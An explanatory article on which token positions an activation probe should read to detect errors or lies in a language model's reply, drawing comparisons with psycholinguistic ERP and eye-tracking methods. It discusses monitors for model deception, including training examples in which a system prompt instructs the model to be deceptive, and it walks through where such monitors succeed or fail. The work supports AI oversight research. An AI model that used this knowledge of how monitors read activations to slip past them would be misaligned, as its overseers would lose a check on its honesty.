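# Which token positions an activation monitor should read

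## What does an activation monitor read, and what is there to choose?

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states and scores some property of what the model is doing, such as whether its answer is wrong or whether it is lying. Its main appeal is low cost. The model already computes those states while writing a reply, so the monitor can reuse them, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) points out. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that having a second language model of similar ability check every exchange could double the cost. That paper's findings informed the monitors that Google runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

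The states exist at every token the model reads or writes, so a reply of a few hundred words has hundreds of them, and someone has to choose which ones the classifier reads. Psycholinguists make a similar choice when they time-lock a brain recording, which means aligning it to the onset of one chosen word.

### Tokens and activations

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Most large models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. *VocabTailor* (2025) explains that frequent words then take few tokens, while rare words break into pieces. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) stress in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that two tokenizers will cut the same text into different numbers of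 tokens. "The last token of the answer" can therefore refer to a whole name in one model and to its final syllable in another.

Chat models also use special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as reserved vocabulary entries that serve a structural purpose. One marks the start of the user's turn, another the start of the assistant's, and another the end of a turn.

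Suppose a user asks, "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model replies, "Good question! The capital is Sydney, a lovely place to visit." The capital is Canberra. These are the positions a monitor might read:

| Position | What stands there | What the model has processed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The template marker that opens the model's turn (without a chat template, the question mark) | The question, and nothing of the reply |
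| Opening words | "Good question!" | The question and a pleasantry |
| Answer span | "Sydney" | Everything up to and including the false answer |
| Last content token | "visit" | The answer and the trailing remark |
| Full stop | "." | The finished sentence |
| End-of-turn token | The special token that closes the reply | The whole exchange |

The definition of the answer span comes from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), which uses the term "exact answer tokens" for the tokens whose modification changes whether the answer is correct, regardless of the text that follows. Changing "Sydney" to "Canberra" makes the reply correct, while changing "lovely" to "pleasant" leaves it wrong, so "Sydney" is an exact answer token and "lovely" is not.

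Each token starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that depends only on the token and its place in the sequence. Each layer of the model then adds to these numbers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the result as a separate running record for each token, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. The activation *h*(*l*, *t*) is the content of that record for token *t* after layer *l*.

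Even a short reply produces many activations. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. If every word of the Sydney reply is one token, the reply has 15 tokens counting punctuation and the end-of-turn marker, which makes 480 activations and nearly two million numbers. Designers commonly pick one layer, often near the middle, which still leaves 15 activations to choose from.

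Tokens exchange information only through a component called attention, and only in one direction. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the output of one attention unit at token *i* as a weighted sum:

output(*i*) = Σ over *j* ≤ *i* of *a*(*i*, *j*) · *x*(*j*) · *W*

Here *x*(*j*) is the activation at token *j* from the previous layer, *W* is a matrix learned in training, and the weight *a*(*i*, *j*) sets how much token *i* takes from token *j*. Because *j* ≤ *i*, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

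If two replies to the same prompt share their first six tokens, they also share the activations at those tokens. No classifier can distinguish "Good question! The capital is Sydney" from "Good question! The capital is Canberra" using only the activations up to and including "is". The model picks each new token using the activation at the token before it, so it picks "Sydney" from the activation at "is". The activation at "Sydney" is computed only when the model reads that token back in as input.

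Only the final token of the reply has access to all of the text, which is the usual argument for reading it. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives this as the reason people commonly probe the last generated token. But the token's activation may not store everything the token can access. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model learns to draw a distinction only if the distinction helps it predict text. An end-of-turn token can draw on the fact that "Sydney" was false, but whether its activation holds any trace of that depends on whether the trace was ever useful for prediction.

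### From an activation to an alarm

The working part of most monitors is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

With three dimensions instead of 4,096, weights of (2, −1, 0.5), an activation of (1, 3, 2) and a constant of 0.4 give a score of 2 − 3 + 1 + 0.4 = 0.4. Many designs then convert the score to a number between 0 and 1. The monitor raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold.

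The weights come from labelled examples. The simplest method subtracts the average activation over the negative examples from the average over the positive ones (false replies, for example) and uses the difference as *w*. The other common method, logistic regression, searches for the weights that best separate the two groups. In both cases, the probe learns from activations at the positions its designer chose.

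Two measures of success matter for everything that follows. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, or in the notation of Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, a benchmark that compares ways of combining tokens:

AUROC = P( score(*x*⁺) > score(*x*⁻) )

Say a probe gives three false replies the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct replies 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a false reply with a correct one, and the false reply scores higher in seven, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) judges its probes by AUROC and leaves out *b*.

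A working monitor has to set a threshold as well as order examples by score. The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples it flags at that threshold. In the toy data, a threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three false replies and wrongly flags one correct reply in three. Raising it to 0.8 removes the false alarm but misses two of the three false replies. Even a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless replies. McKenzie and colleagues consider a high rate tolerable when an alarm only sends the exchange for a closer look, but not when it directly affects the user.

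### Window, pooling, and the rule in training and in use

"We probed the last token" sounds like a complete description of a monitor. It leaves open three separate decisions.

One choice is the read window, the set of tokens whose activations the probe may use. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, call it the detection mask and place it "where the behaviour lives". For deception, they include only tokens from the assistant's reply. Their training examples begin with a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that declares the assistant either honest or deceptive, and a probe that could read this prompt could score perfectly by spotting the word "deceptive". To detect high-stakes conversations, where the model's actions could have serious real-world consequences, they also include the user's words, since the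 stakes depend on the whole situation. For this task they exclude template tokens, because these are identical in both classes and made up 53% of the tokens in a training example.

Which token a last-token monitor reads depends on its window. In the Sydney reply, if the window covers the whole exchange, the last token is the end-of-turn marker. If the window excludes special tokens, the last token is the full stop, which is where the single-token probes in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) would read. If it also excludes punctuation, the last token is "visit", and if it covers only the answer span, the last token is "Sydney". The end-of-turn marker also varies: *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) notes that model families use different tokens for it, and a reply that hits a length limit has none, so its last token is wherever the text broke off.

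Pooling, the rule that turns many activations or scores into one score, is a separate choice. A monitor can keep only the last token, average over the window, take the highest score, or learn how much weight to give each token. The effect of each rule depends on the window. With averaging, "Sydney" counts for one fifteenth of the score if the window is the whole 15-token reply, and a quarter if it is only "The capital is Sydney". Agarwal complains that published work typically uses one pooling rule without trying others, while the dataset, the layer and the method of fitting the probe all change from paper to paper. That makes it hard to tell what the pooling contributed.

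The remaining decision, often left unstated, is whether the probe follows the same rule in training and in use. Sadeghi and Becker distinguish *estimation*, which computes the weights from the training texts, from *scoring*, which applies those weights to a new text. Their main probes use the last token for both. One variant keeps the weights from the last token but applies them to every token of a new text and takes the maximum. Another averages the activations in both steps. Of the three, only the mixed variant risks a mismatch between the two steps. Mid-sentence activations have a different average and spread from those at full stops, so weights fitted to full stops may fit "Sydney" badly. A poor score would then reflect the mismatch and be weak evidence of how much information "Sydney" holds.

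Some designers deliberately combine token scores one way in training and another in use. Kramár and colleagues describe a probe that learns its weights from scores averaged over the whole input. In use, it keeps a running average that favours recent tokens and reports the highest value that average reaches. This is meant to catch a short harmful passage that a plain average over a very long text would dilute. Anyone comparing two monitors fairly therefore has to state how each combined scores at both stages.

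### Errors and lies

The Sydney reply is false, so it is an error. Orgad and colleagues use "error" broadly, for anything from factual slips to failures of reasoning, regardless of why the model went wrong. Whether the reply is also a lie depends partly on what the model believed. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. It defines inaccuracy as holding a false belief.

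It is contested whether language models have beliefs in the human sense, so "belief" needs a working definition here. Ren and colleagues take a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided its answers to related questions agree. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent and look for "knowing falsehoods". They accept any of three grounds for attributing a belief: the conversation contains clear evidence for the fact, the model states the fact once the pressure to deny it is gone, or training instilled the fact, meaning the model could not have fitted its training data without it.

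By these tests, a model that answers "Sydney" under every neutral phrasing has made an honest mistake. A model that answers "Canberra" when asked neutrally, but "Sydney" when its instructions tell it to mislead tourists, has lied, even though the two "Sydney" replies can be identical. A model can also lie with a correct answer, by saying "Canberra" to mislead someone while holding Sydney to be the capital. A monitor trained on replies labelled only as correct or incorrect therefore learns to detect errors rather than lies. Ren and colleagues make the same complaint about benchmarks that are presented as measures of honesty but mostly measure accuracy.

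The distinction affects where a monitor should read. For an error, the answer span is an obvious place. The Sydney reply and its Canberra twin have the same activations up to and including "is", so a monitor can't tell them apart before the city name. Activations on the prompt and opening words can show at most how likely the model is to get such a question right. Orgad and colleagues object to reading the last prompt token for this reason. A model sampled several times on one question may answer correctly in some samples and wrongly in others, but the activation at the end of the prompt is the same every time.

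A lie can start earlier, in the system prompt. If the instruction to mislead tourists is there, every token of the reply can draw on it, including "Good". Bajwa and Poesio rely on this in their deception examples. They cut the last five words off a true statement and place the remaining fragment under an honest and a deceptive system prompt. The fragment contains no false words and is identical in both versions, so any difference between the activations must come from the prompt. They call such cases context-defined, as opposed to content-defined deception, which shows in the wording of the reply.

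A probe that fires as early as "Good" may have detected the instruction to mislead, which the model could still ignore. The model says nothing false until "Sydney". At that point, a lie should differ from an honest mistake only in that the lying model also has "Canberra" available, from its context or its training. If the activations reflect this conflict, it could appear at "is", where the model selects the next word; at "Sydney" itself; or later, while the model goes on to recommend the city as a capital worth visiting. The architecture permits all three, and we can only find out which occur by measuring.

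## How do psycholinguists decide which word to measure?

Psycholinguists study how people produce and understand language, often by measuring a reader's response word by word. Like the designer of a monitor, they have a measurement at every position, but the effect they are looking for may appear at only a few. They usually solve this by writing sets of sentences that first differ in the property under study at one known word, called the critical word, and measuring the response there.

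### Brain waves, button presses and gaze

Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity continuously while a person reads. As McWeeny and Norton (2020) explain in *Understanding event-related potentials (ERPs) in clinical and basic language and communication disorders*, the recording after any one word also contains unrelated brain activity and electrical noise. Researchers therefore present many sentences of each type. They cut out the stretch of recording around each critical word, align the stretches so that the word appears at time zero, and average them. The result is an event-related potential, or ERP. If the recording *x* on trial *k* is a shared response *s* plus noise *n*, then over *N* trials

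ERP(*t*) = (1/*N*) · Σ over *k* of *x*ₖ(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + (1/*N*) · Σ over *k* of *n*ₖ(*t*)

When the noise is independent from trial to trial, averaging *N* trials divides its typical size by the square root of *N*. Noise of 10 microvolts per trial shrinks to about 1.6 microvolts over 40 trials. Averaging also flattens any response that comes at a different moment in each stretch, so the stretches have to be aligned correctly. Researchers name most peaks in an ERP after their direction and timing. The N400, for example, is a negative peak about 400 milliseconds after the word appears.

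The other two common measures are reading times. *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues, 2024) describes both. In self-paced reading, the screen shows one piece of text at a time and the reader presses a button to move on. The time until the press is the only measurement for each piece. In eye-tracking, the whole text stays on the screen while a camera follows the reader's gaze. For each word, this gives the length of the first fixation (a pause of the eye), the time before the eye leaves the word, the total time including later returns, and how often readers skip the word.

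### The discovery of the N400

In *Reading Senseless Sentences*, Kutas and Hillyard (1980) had each participant read 160 seven-word sentences at one word per second. In a random quarter of them, the seventh word did not fit. One group read moderately odd endings such as "He took a sip from the waterfall", and another read strongly odd ones such as "He took a sip from the transmitter".

In both groups, the odd word produced a negative wave that began about 250 milliseconds after the word appeared and peaked at about 400. Kutas and Hillyard measured the wave's height against the average voltage in the 100 milliseconds before the word (the baseline interval). The wave was larger for the strongly odd endings and appeared in all 12 participants who read them. This was surprising because earlier research had linked unexpected events to a positive wave. A third group did show a positive wave when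 the word in the same position made sense but was printed in larger letters.

A word can also produce an N400 without being a mistake. McWeeny and Norton give the example "Do not touch the wet dog", where "dog" makes sense but produces an N400 because readers expect "paint".

### Rules for a fair comparison

In that first experiment, each critical word was the last word of its sentence, which later experimenters try to avoid. Readers seem to do extra work at the end of a sentence to tie its parts together, and that work can overlap with the response to the word itself. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, put at least three more words after each critical word. For the same reason, Haase, Spychalska and Werning (2019), in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, tested the word "actor" in sentences like "George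 Clooney currently is an actor in the USA", where the closing phrase doesn't affect whether the sentence is true.

The words before the critical word should match across conditions. A response to one word can spill over into the measurements of the next, so an earlier difference can pass for an effect of the critical word. An experiment from 2004, which Haase and colleagues recount, shows the rule at work. Thirty Dutch readers saw three versions of a sentence, one word every 600 milliseconds:

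- "The Dutch trains are **yellow** and very crowded" (true, as Dutch readers know)
- "The Dutch trains are **white** and very crowded" (false, though trains can be white)
- "The Dutch trains are **sour** and very crowded" (nonsense, since trains have no taste)

The sentences are identical up to the adjective. Both "white", which makes the sentence false but sensible, and "sour", which makes it senseless, produced a larger N400 than "yellow", and the effect was slightly larger for "sour". The two effects started and peaked at the same time, so readers registered the false word as fast as the senseless one. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to detect false statements at the word that makes them false.

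But "yellow", "white" and "sour" are different words, and word frequency alone can change the N400. Many experimenters therefore prefer to keep the critical word constant and vary the context. Haase and colleagues describe a study that did this with "Zebras are stripy", "Ladybirds are stripy" and "Thoughts are stripy".

No single pair of sentences can satisfy both rules. If two sentences match in every word up to and including the critical one, the reader has seen the same text twice and has no basis for responding differently. The way out is to cross two factors, as Nieuwland and Kuperberg did with sets of four:

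- True: "With proper equipment, scuba-diving is very **safe**…"
- True: "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very **dangerous**…"
- False: "With proper equipment, scuba-diving is very **dangerous**…"
- False: "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very **safe**…"

The two true versions together contain the same words as the two false ones, with "safe", "dangerous", "is" and "isn't" each appearing once in each pair. A difference between the two pairs' averages must therefore come from how the words combine rather than from any one word.

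Experimenters should also fix the region they will analyse before they see the data. Self-paced reading forces them to, because the text must be divided before anyone reads it. In eye-tracking, the analyst can redraw the boundaries between words or phrases afterwards. With ERPs, the word is fixed but the time window often isn't. Kutas and Hillyard measured from 300 to 600 milliseconds after the word, and Nieuwland and Kuperberg from 300 to 450. The choice can affect the result, and Nieuwland and Kuperberg's main effect was statistically detectable in their chosen window but not in the windows just before and after it. An analyst who tries several windows and reports the best one will sometimes report noise as an effect.

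### The right word can show the wrong property

The Dutch train sentences are all affirmative, and in affirmative sentences a false word is often also a poorly fitting one. To pull the two apart, Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, added the word "not". Participants saw simple sentences in parts ("A sparrow / is not / a vehicle") and judged whether each was true. The table shows the pattern at the final noun, using robins:

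| Sentence | Truth | Robin and final noun | N400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | True | Related | Smaller |
| A robin is a tree | False | Unrelated | Larger |
| A robin is not a bird | False | Related | Smaller |
| A robin is not a tree | True | Unrelated | Larger |

The N400 varied with the third column, not with the second. If the study had included only the first two rows, the N400 would have looked like a signal of falsehood. Fischler and colleagues concluded that readers first work out the statement inside the negation ("a robin is a tree") and deal with the "not" afterwards. They had measured at the right word, the one that settles whether the sentence is true, but the response there didn't reflect whether the whole sentence was true.

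Nieuwland and Kuperberg replied that people rarely say things like "A robin is not a tree", because speakers normally use "not" to deny something a listener might have believed. They asked students to rate how natural the sentences sounded, then compared 120 sets in which the true negated version sounded natural with 120 in which it didn't. The scuba-diving set is in the natural group, where true negated sentences averaged 3.9 out of 5 for naturalness. "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" is in the other group, where they averaged 1.9.

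In the natural group, false words produced a larger N400 than true ones, with or without "not". In the unnatural group, this held only for affirmative sentences, and in negated sentences true and false words produced similarly large N400s. Nieuwland and Kuperberg took the natural group's result as evidence that readers can apply "not" immediately, but allowed that people may still sometimes process negation in two stages. Their word pairs also differed less in relatedness than "bird" and "tree" do, so relatedness was less likely to outweigh the effect of truth.

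Later results are mixed. Haase and colleagues made the critical words more alike by using pairs of professions, as in "George Clooney is not a singer" (true) and "George Clooney is not an actor" (false). False words again produced a larger N400 in affirmative sentences. In negated sentences, the difference went in the opposite direction but was not statistically significant. *Informative Use of Negation* describes a task in which people guess the meanings of invented words. "Not" is highly informative in this task, but the N400 was still insensitive to it. By contrast, *The N400 is not blind to truth-value violations in predictable negated contexts* (Farshchi, 2026) used opposites and did find an effect. After a passage about a patient deeply asleep following surgery, "the patient was not asleep" produced a larger N400 than "the patient was not awake", though these results are preliminary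 and come from 15 participants.

Predictability could explain much of the disagreement. *Disentangling inhibition and prediction in negation processing* (2024) points out that "The Nile is in…" has few true endings while "The Nile is not in…" has a vast number, which makes the negated sentence's ending hard to predict. *To predict or not to predict* varied how many continuations a picture allowed. True sentences produced a smaller N400 when the picture strongly favoured one continuation, whether or not the sentence was negated. On this account, the N400 tracks truth only when the word that makes the sentence true is also the expected one. Readers could plausibly expect "dangerous" in "scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", but are much less likely to expect it in "bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous".

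Farshchi's data support the same conclusion. "Awake" was true in two kinds of context, and its N400 was larger where the context made it harder to predict. The experiment did not test a false word in the less predictable context, which could have shown whether truth has a separate effect. For now, the N400 looks more like a measure of how well a word fits the reader's expectations than of truth.

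Results can also depend on when researchers measure the response to a word. In a listening experiment, *Brain responses to negated and affirmative meanings in the auditory modality* found no N400 effect for words that didn't fit a sentence containing "not", but found a larger positive wave in a later time window. A researcher who had measured only the N400 would have concluded that listeners hadn't noticed the mismatch.

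Results from a probe trained at the answer span have the same ambiguity. If the probe separates "The capital of Australia is Sydney" from "The capital of Australia is Canberra", it may have learned truth or how well the city fits the question. Testing negated versions of the sentences would help tell these apart. "The capital of Australia is not Sydney" is true, so a probe for false statements should give it a low score. If the score at "Sydney" stays high, the probe has learned something other than the truth of the sentence.

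### From words to tokens

To apply any of this to a language model, we need a way to find the critical word among the model's tokens. Giulianelli and colleagues argue that experimenters write and divide their sentences as strings of characters, without regard to any tokenizer, so a region of interest should be a stretch of characters too. We then also have to decide which region each space belongs to. In "Anne lost control and laughed", the region for the third word could be "control", " control" with the space before it, or "control " with the space after. Common versions of byte-pair encoding attach the space to the start of the next token. Traditional eye-tracking studies also count the preceding space as part of the word, while several digital collections of reading times divide the gap on the screen equally between the two words, which is impossible when the space is a single character.

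Giulianelli and colleagues used surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a piece of text, which predicts how long people spend reading it. Surprisal can be computed for any stretch of characters by adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that begin with those characters. Suppose that after "Anne lost" a toy model gives 0.20 to the token " control", 0.04 to " consciousness" and 0.01 to " con", and that no other sequence begins with " con". The characters " con" then have a probability of 0.25 and a surprisal of 2 bits. In a real model the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the text, so Giulianelli and colleagues approximate the sum.

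Activations don't allow this, because a model that reads " control" as one token has no separate activation for "con". The designer of a monitor has to mark the answer in characters, find every token that overlaps it, and choose among them. If the tokenizer splits "Sydney" into "Syd" and "ney", only the activation at "ney" is computed from the complete name. If a token extends past the edge of the answer, the designer must either include the extra characters or leave out part of the answer.

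In the same work, Giulianelli and colleagues also question whether the region itself is the best place to look. They separate the region, where they take the human measurement, from the focal area, an overlapping stretch of text whose surprisal they use to explain that measurement. For predicting how often readers skip a word, the surprisal of its first three characters had about twice the explanatory power of the surprisal of the whole word. This makes sense because readers decide to skip a word while still looking at an earlier one, when they can make out only its first few letters. For reading times, focal areas that extended into the next word did better than the whole word in one dataset, while in two others the opening characters did about as well as the whole word. A monitor's designer can likewise label replies by the answer span but read a neighbouring token.

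### Where the comparison with a language model breaks down

Controlled comparison is as applicable to probes as to ERPs, because in both cases a difference at the chosen position can come from something other than the property of interest. Bajwa and Poesio's deception examples keep the critical word constant by placing the same fragment under an honest and a deceptive prompt. Matching probably matters even more for probes than for ERPs. An ERP researcher looks for a known wave at a few dozen electrodes at most, while training a probe means searching thousands of numbers for anything that separates the two sets of examples, including the length or rarity of the critical word.

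Matching is also harder for a monitor in use, because it has to work on replies that the model writes itself. Researchers can control every word of the prepared sentences they give to participants or to a model, but nobody designed these replies, so the false ones will differ from the true ones in many ways at once.

Human and model measurements also differ in timing. A brain response unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds after a word, so the researcher picks both a word and a time window. A model's activations are ordered by token and layer, not by clock time. Choosing a layer somewhat resembles choosing a window, since later layers build on earlier ones, but the number of layers is fixed. A person who meets a difficult word can slow down or look back, whereas a standard language model passes every token through the same number of layers, and any further work has to happen at later tokens.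 Reading time therefore has no direct counterpart in the activations at a single token, and an effect that appears late in a human response to one word might appear in a model only several tokens later.

Human readers also see letters to the right of the word they are looking at, so a measurement on one word can reflect the next. A model attends only to the current and earlier tokens, so an activation can contain a prediction of the next word but no information from the word itself.

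The largest practical difference is noise. Running the same text through the same model twice gives identical activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so researchers don't need to average 40 recordings to measure the activations at "Sydney". They still need many different sentences, because each has its own topic and wording, and a probe trained on only a few could learn those instead of the property it is meant to detect.

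ERP researchers can work with averages, but a monitor has to classify each reply individually. Kutas and Hillyard found an N400 in every participant who read the strongly odd endings, but each participant's curve averaged up to 40 odd sentences. Their result shows that odd and ordinary endings differ on average, but leaves open whether a single odd ending could be identified from its own recording. Similarly, a position where false and true answers differ clearly on average may still be a poor place to read if the individual scores overlap.

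## Is the signal strongest at the words that state the answer?

The answer span, the words that state the answer, is the closest thing a reply has to a critical word. Error probes before Orgad and colleagues' work read a fixed position instead, usually the last token of the reply or of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues were the first to compare those positions with the answer span, and they found that for questions with one short answer, probes usually detected errors better at the span.

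### A probe for every layer and position

Orgad and colleagues used four models, the base and instruct versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, which have seven and eight billion parameters. The base versions only continue text, while the instruct versions were trained further to follow instructions. The ten datasets cover different kinds of mistake. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles test recall of facts. Two others supply documents along with the question. Math contains word problems. In Winobias and Winogrande, the model has to identify which noun a pronoun refers to. In NLI it judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in IMDB whether a film review is positive.

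The models generated answers of any length using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so each question has exactly one reply. For most datasets, a reply counted as correct if the reference answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. The researchers removed refusals, then trained a separate logistic-regression probe for each layer and each position. Fitting each position's weights to its own activations avoids a mismatch between training and use.

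Replies differ in length, so the researchers aligned them on the answer. They marked the token before the answer, the first and last tokens of the answer, and the token after it. The pattern was much the same in nearly all models and datasets. Errors were fairly easy to detect right after the prompt and harder to detect during the opening words. Detection peaked at the answer, then dropped and partly recovered towards the end of the reply. It worked best in the middle layers or somewhat later ones.

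These are the AUROCs for the two instruct models on three of the datasets, with the best layer chosen separately for each position:

| Where the probe reads | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Winobias | Llama, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
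| Last token of the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

For Mistral on Math, reading activations at the answer instead of at the end of the reply cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 26% to 8%. For Llama on TriviaQA, the same change improves the score by only 0.02, which would hardly justify the added complexity.

In the full results, the last answer token scored higher than the last token of the reply in 38 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The average gain across all 40 was 0.09. The largest gain was on Winobias with the base version of Llama, from 0.59 to 0.91. Both exceptions were base models on the film questions, where the last token of the reply was ahead by 0.01 and 0.02.

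The answer scored lower than the end of the question in only one case, the base version of Mistral on NLI, where the answer scored 0.84 and the end of the question 0.88. The prompt in this task already contains both sentences, so a model could work out how they relate before it starts to answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because with the instruct version of Mistral on the same task, the answer scored 0.93 and the end of the question 0.79.

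Part of the benefit may come from ignoring irrelevant words. One of the simpler error detectors in the study uses the lowest logit in the reply instead of activations. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, this detector scored 0.63 over the whole reply and 0.75 over the answer tokens alone. With the base version of Mistral, the lowest probability among the answer tokens scored 0.85, slightly better than the best probe on the same questions. But restricting the detector to the answer doesn't always help. On Winobias, it lowered the instruct model's logit score from 0.59 to 0.53, while the probe reached 0.92.

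### The last token of the answer

The last token of the answer span did better than the first token or the token just before the answer, probably because names often take several tokens. When Orgad and colleagues asked Mistral-7b-instruct 30 times who wrote the novel *The Kill List*, its wrong answers included "Barry Lancet" and "Barry Lincoff", so the first name alone doesn't identify the answer.

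The token after the answer, which is the comma in the Sydney reply, performed about as well as the last answer token. Small mistakes about where an answer ends may therefore do little harm, provided the monitor reads slightly too late rather than too early.

### Does the result hold elsewhere?

Newer evidence supports a broader claim, that the signal is stronger in the reply than in the prompt. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) studied Qwen3.5-9B with and without retrieved passages in the prompt. They divided each text into passages, question and answer, and found that the usable signal was concentrated in the answer even when passages were present. But they counted everything the model wrote in response as the answer, so the result does not show whether words that state the answer, such as "Sydney", are better places to read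 than other words in the reply, such as "lovely".

One comparison by Liu and colleagues is less favourable to the answer span. They rebuilt 23 earlier detectors, including Orgad and colleagues' probe and an older one called SAPLMA, which reads the final token. Without passages, the two tied at 0.795 on new questions from the datasets used for training. Neither probe had trained on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects from the famous to the obscure, where SAPLMA scored 0.889 and the Orgad probe 0.859. SAPLMA also scored higher on the other two unfamiliar datasets. It uses a small neural network instead of a linear probe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token position. Still, the result is a reason to test the answer span against a good last-token probe before adopting it.

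### Finding the answer in a free-form reply

Orgad and colleagues had to locate the answer in each reply before they could read the activations there. For tasks with only a few possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", they used simple rules. For open questions, they first searched the reply for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they gave the question and the reply to Mistral-7b-instruct and asked it to copy out the short answer, or to write "NO ANSWER" if there was none. They tried up to five times and checked that the copied text occurred in the reply. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, each of the four models extracted answers from its own replies, with success rates of 95% to 99%.

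Searching for the reference answer saves computation, but it makes the method of locating the span depend on the label, because the search locates the span in correct replies and the extracting model locates it in wrong ones. If the extractor tends to copy a little too much, it might mark "Sydney, a lovely place" in a wrong reply, while the search marks only "Canberra" in a correct one. The last token of the span would then differ between wrong and correct replies for a reason unrelated to truth, and a probe could learn that difference.

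Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) avoided this shortcut in a later study, *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*. They told GPT-4o to extract the answer from every reply, whether or not it was correct, and found by manual checking that the extractions were right 96.6% of the time. A probe at the last answer token of Llama-3-8b scored 0.78 on TriviaQA, while Orgad and colleagues got 0.82 with up to five times as many training examples. The signal at the answer evidently survives without the shortcut, but this score alone doesn't show how much of its advantage over other positions remains.

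A live monitor has no reference answer to search for in the reply. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who already had the right answer wouldn't need the probe. The monitor must therefore run an extractor on every reply to find the answer, which loses some of the efficiency that made activation probes attractive. Orgad and colleagues suggest training a small system just for extraction.

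The monitor also has to keep every token's activations until the extractor finishes. The storage is manageable, since one layer of a 500-token reply takes about 4 megabytes in a model with 4,096 two-byte numbers per activation. The delay matters more. If the extractor needs the finished reply, the monitor can't flag the mistake when the model writes "Sydney", and the user may already have read it by the time the monitor does.

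Some replies contain no answer. Orgad and colleagues excluded questions for which they couldn't extract a valid answer, because otherwise a probe might have learned that a missing answer usually means a wrong reply. A monitor in use can't exclude such cases, and they can be common. When Sadeghi and Becker told three models that they could say "I don't know", the models did so on 57% to 78% of PopQA questions. For replies without an answer, the monitor needs a fallback token position with its own probe and threshold.

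Other replies contain several answers, but the definition of the answer span assumes one question with one short answer. If a model writes "Sydney, or rather Canberra", Orgad and colleagues' rule marks the reply as wrong because the wrong city comes first, although most readers would take Canberra as the answer. A biography may contain twenty separate claims, each with its own span and truth value. Orgad and colleagues left open-ended tasks to later research, suggesting only that a monitor for summaries might read the most meaningful names. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects more generally that nobody knows in advance where the relevant token will be.

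A monitor can get near the answer without an extractor. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* reads the last token of the first sentence the model writes, which consistently worked better than reading the last token of the whole reply. This rule works when the model answers straight away. In the Sydney reply, however, the first sentence is "Good question!", so the monitor would read the exclamation mark and miss the error.

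A model can also learn to find the answer without being told where it is. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes an encoder (a model that turns text into vectors) that gives each token of a reply a weight and was trained without labels for individual tokens. On TriviaQA replies from Mistral-7B, the heaviest token fell inside the correct answer in 167 of 232 cases (72%), compared with 3.9% for a randomly chosen token. This check only covers replies that contain the correct answer, so it doesn't show how well the encoder finds wrong answers, which matters most for a monitor.

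### Why answer tokens carry the signal

Luo and colleagues asked whether a probe's verdict, read at the answer, depends on the link between the answer and the question's key words or on the answer alone. If the question is "What is the capital of South Carolina?" and the reply is "It is Columbia", the verdict is read at "Columbia" and the key words are "capital" and "South Carolina". They tested 12 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four question sets.

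They first estimated how much each verdict depended on the flow of attention from question to answer. The estimates formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. This suggested that the probe relied on the question for some replies and hardly at all for others.

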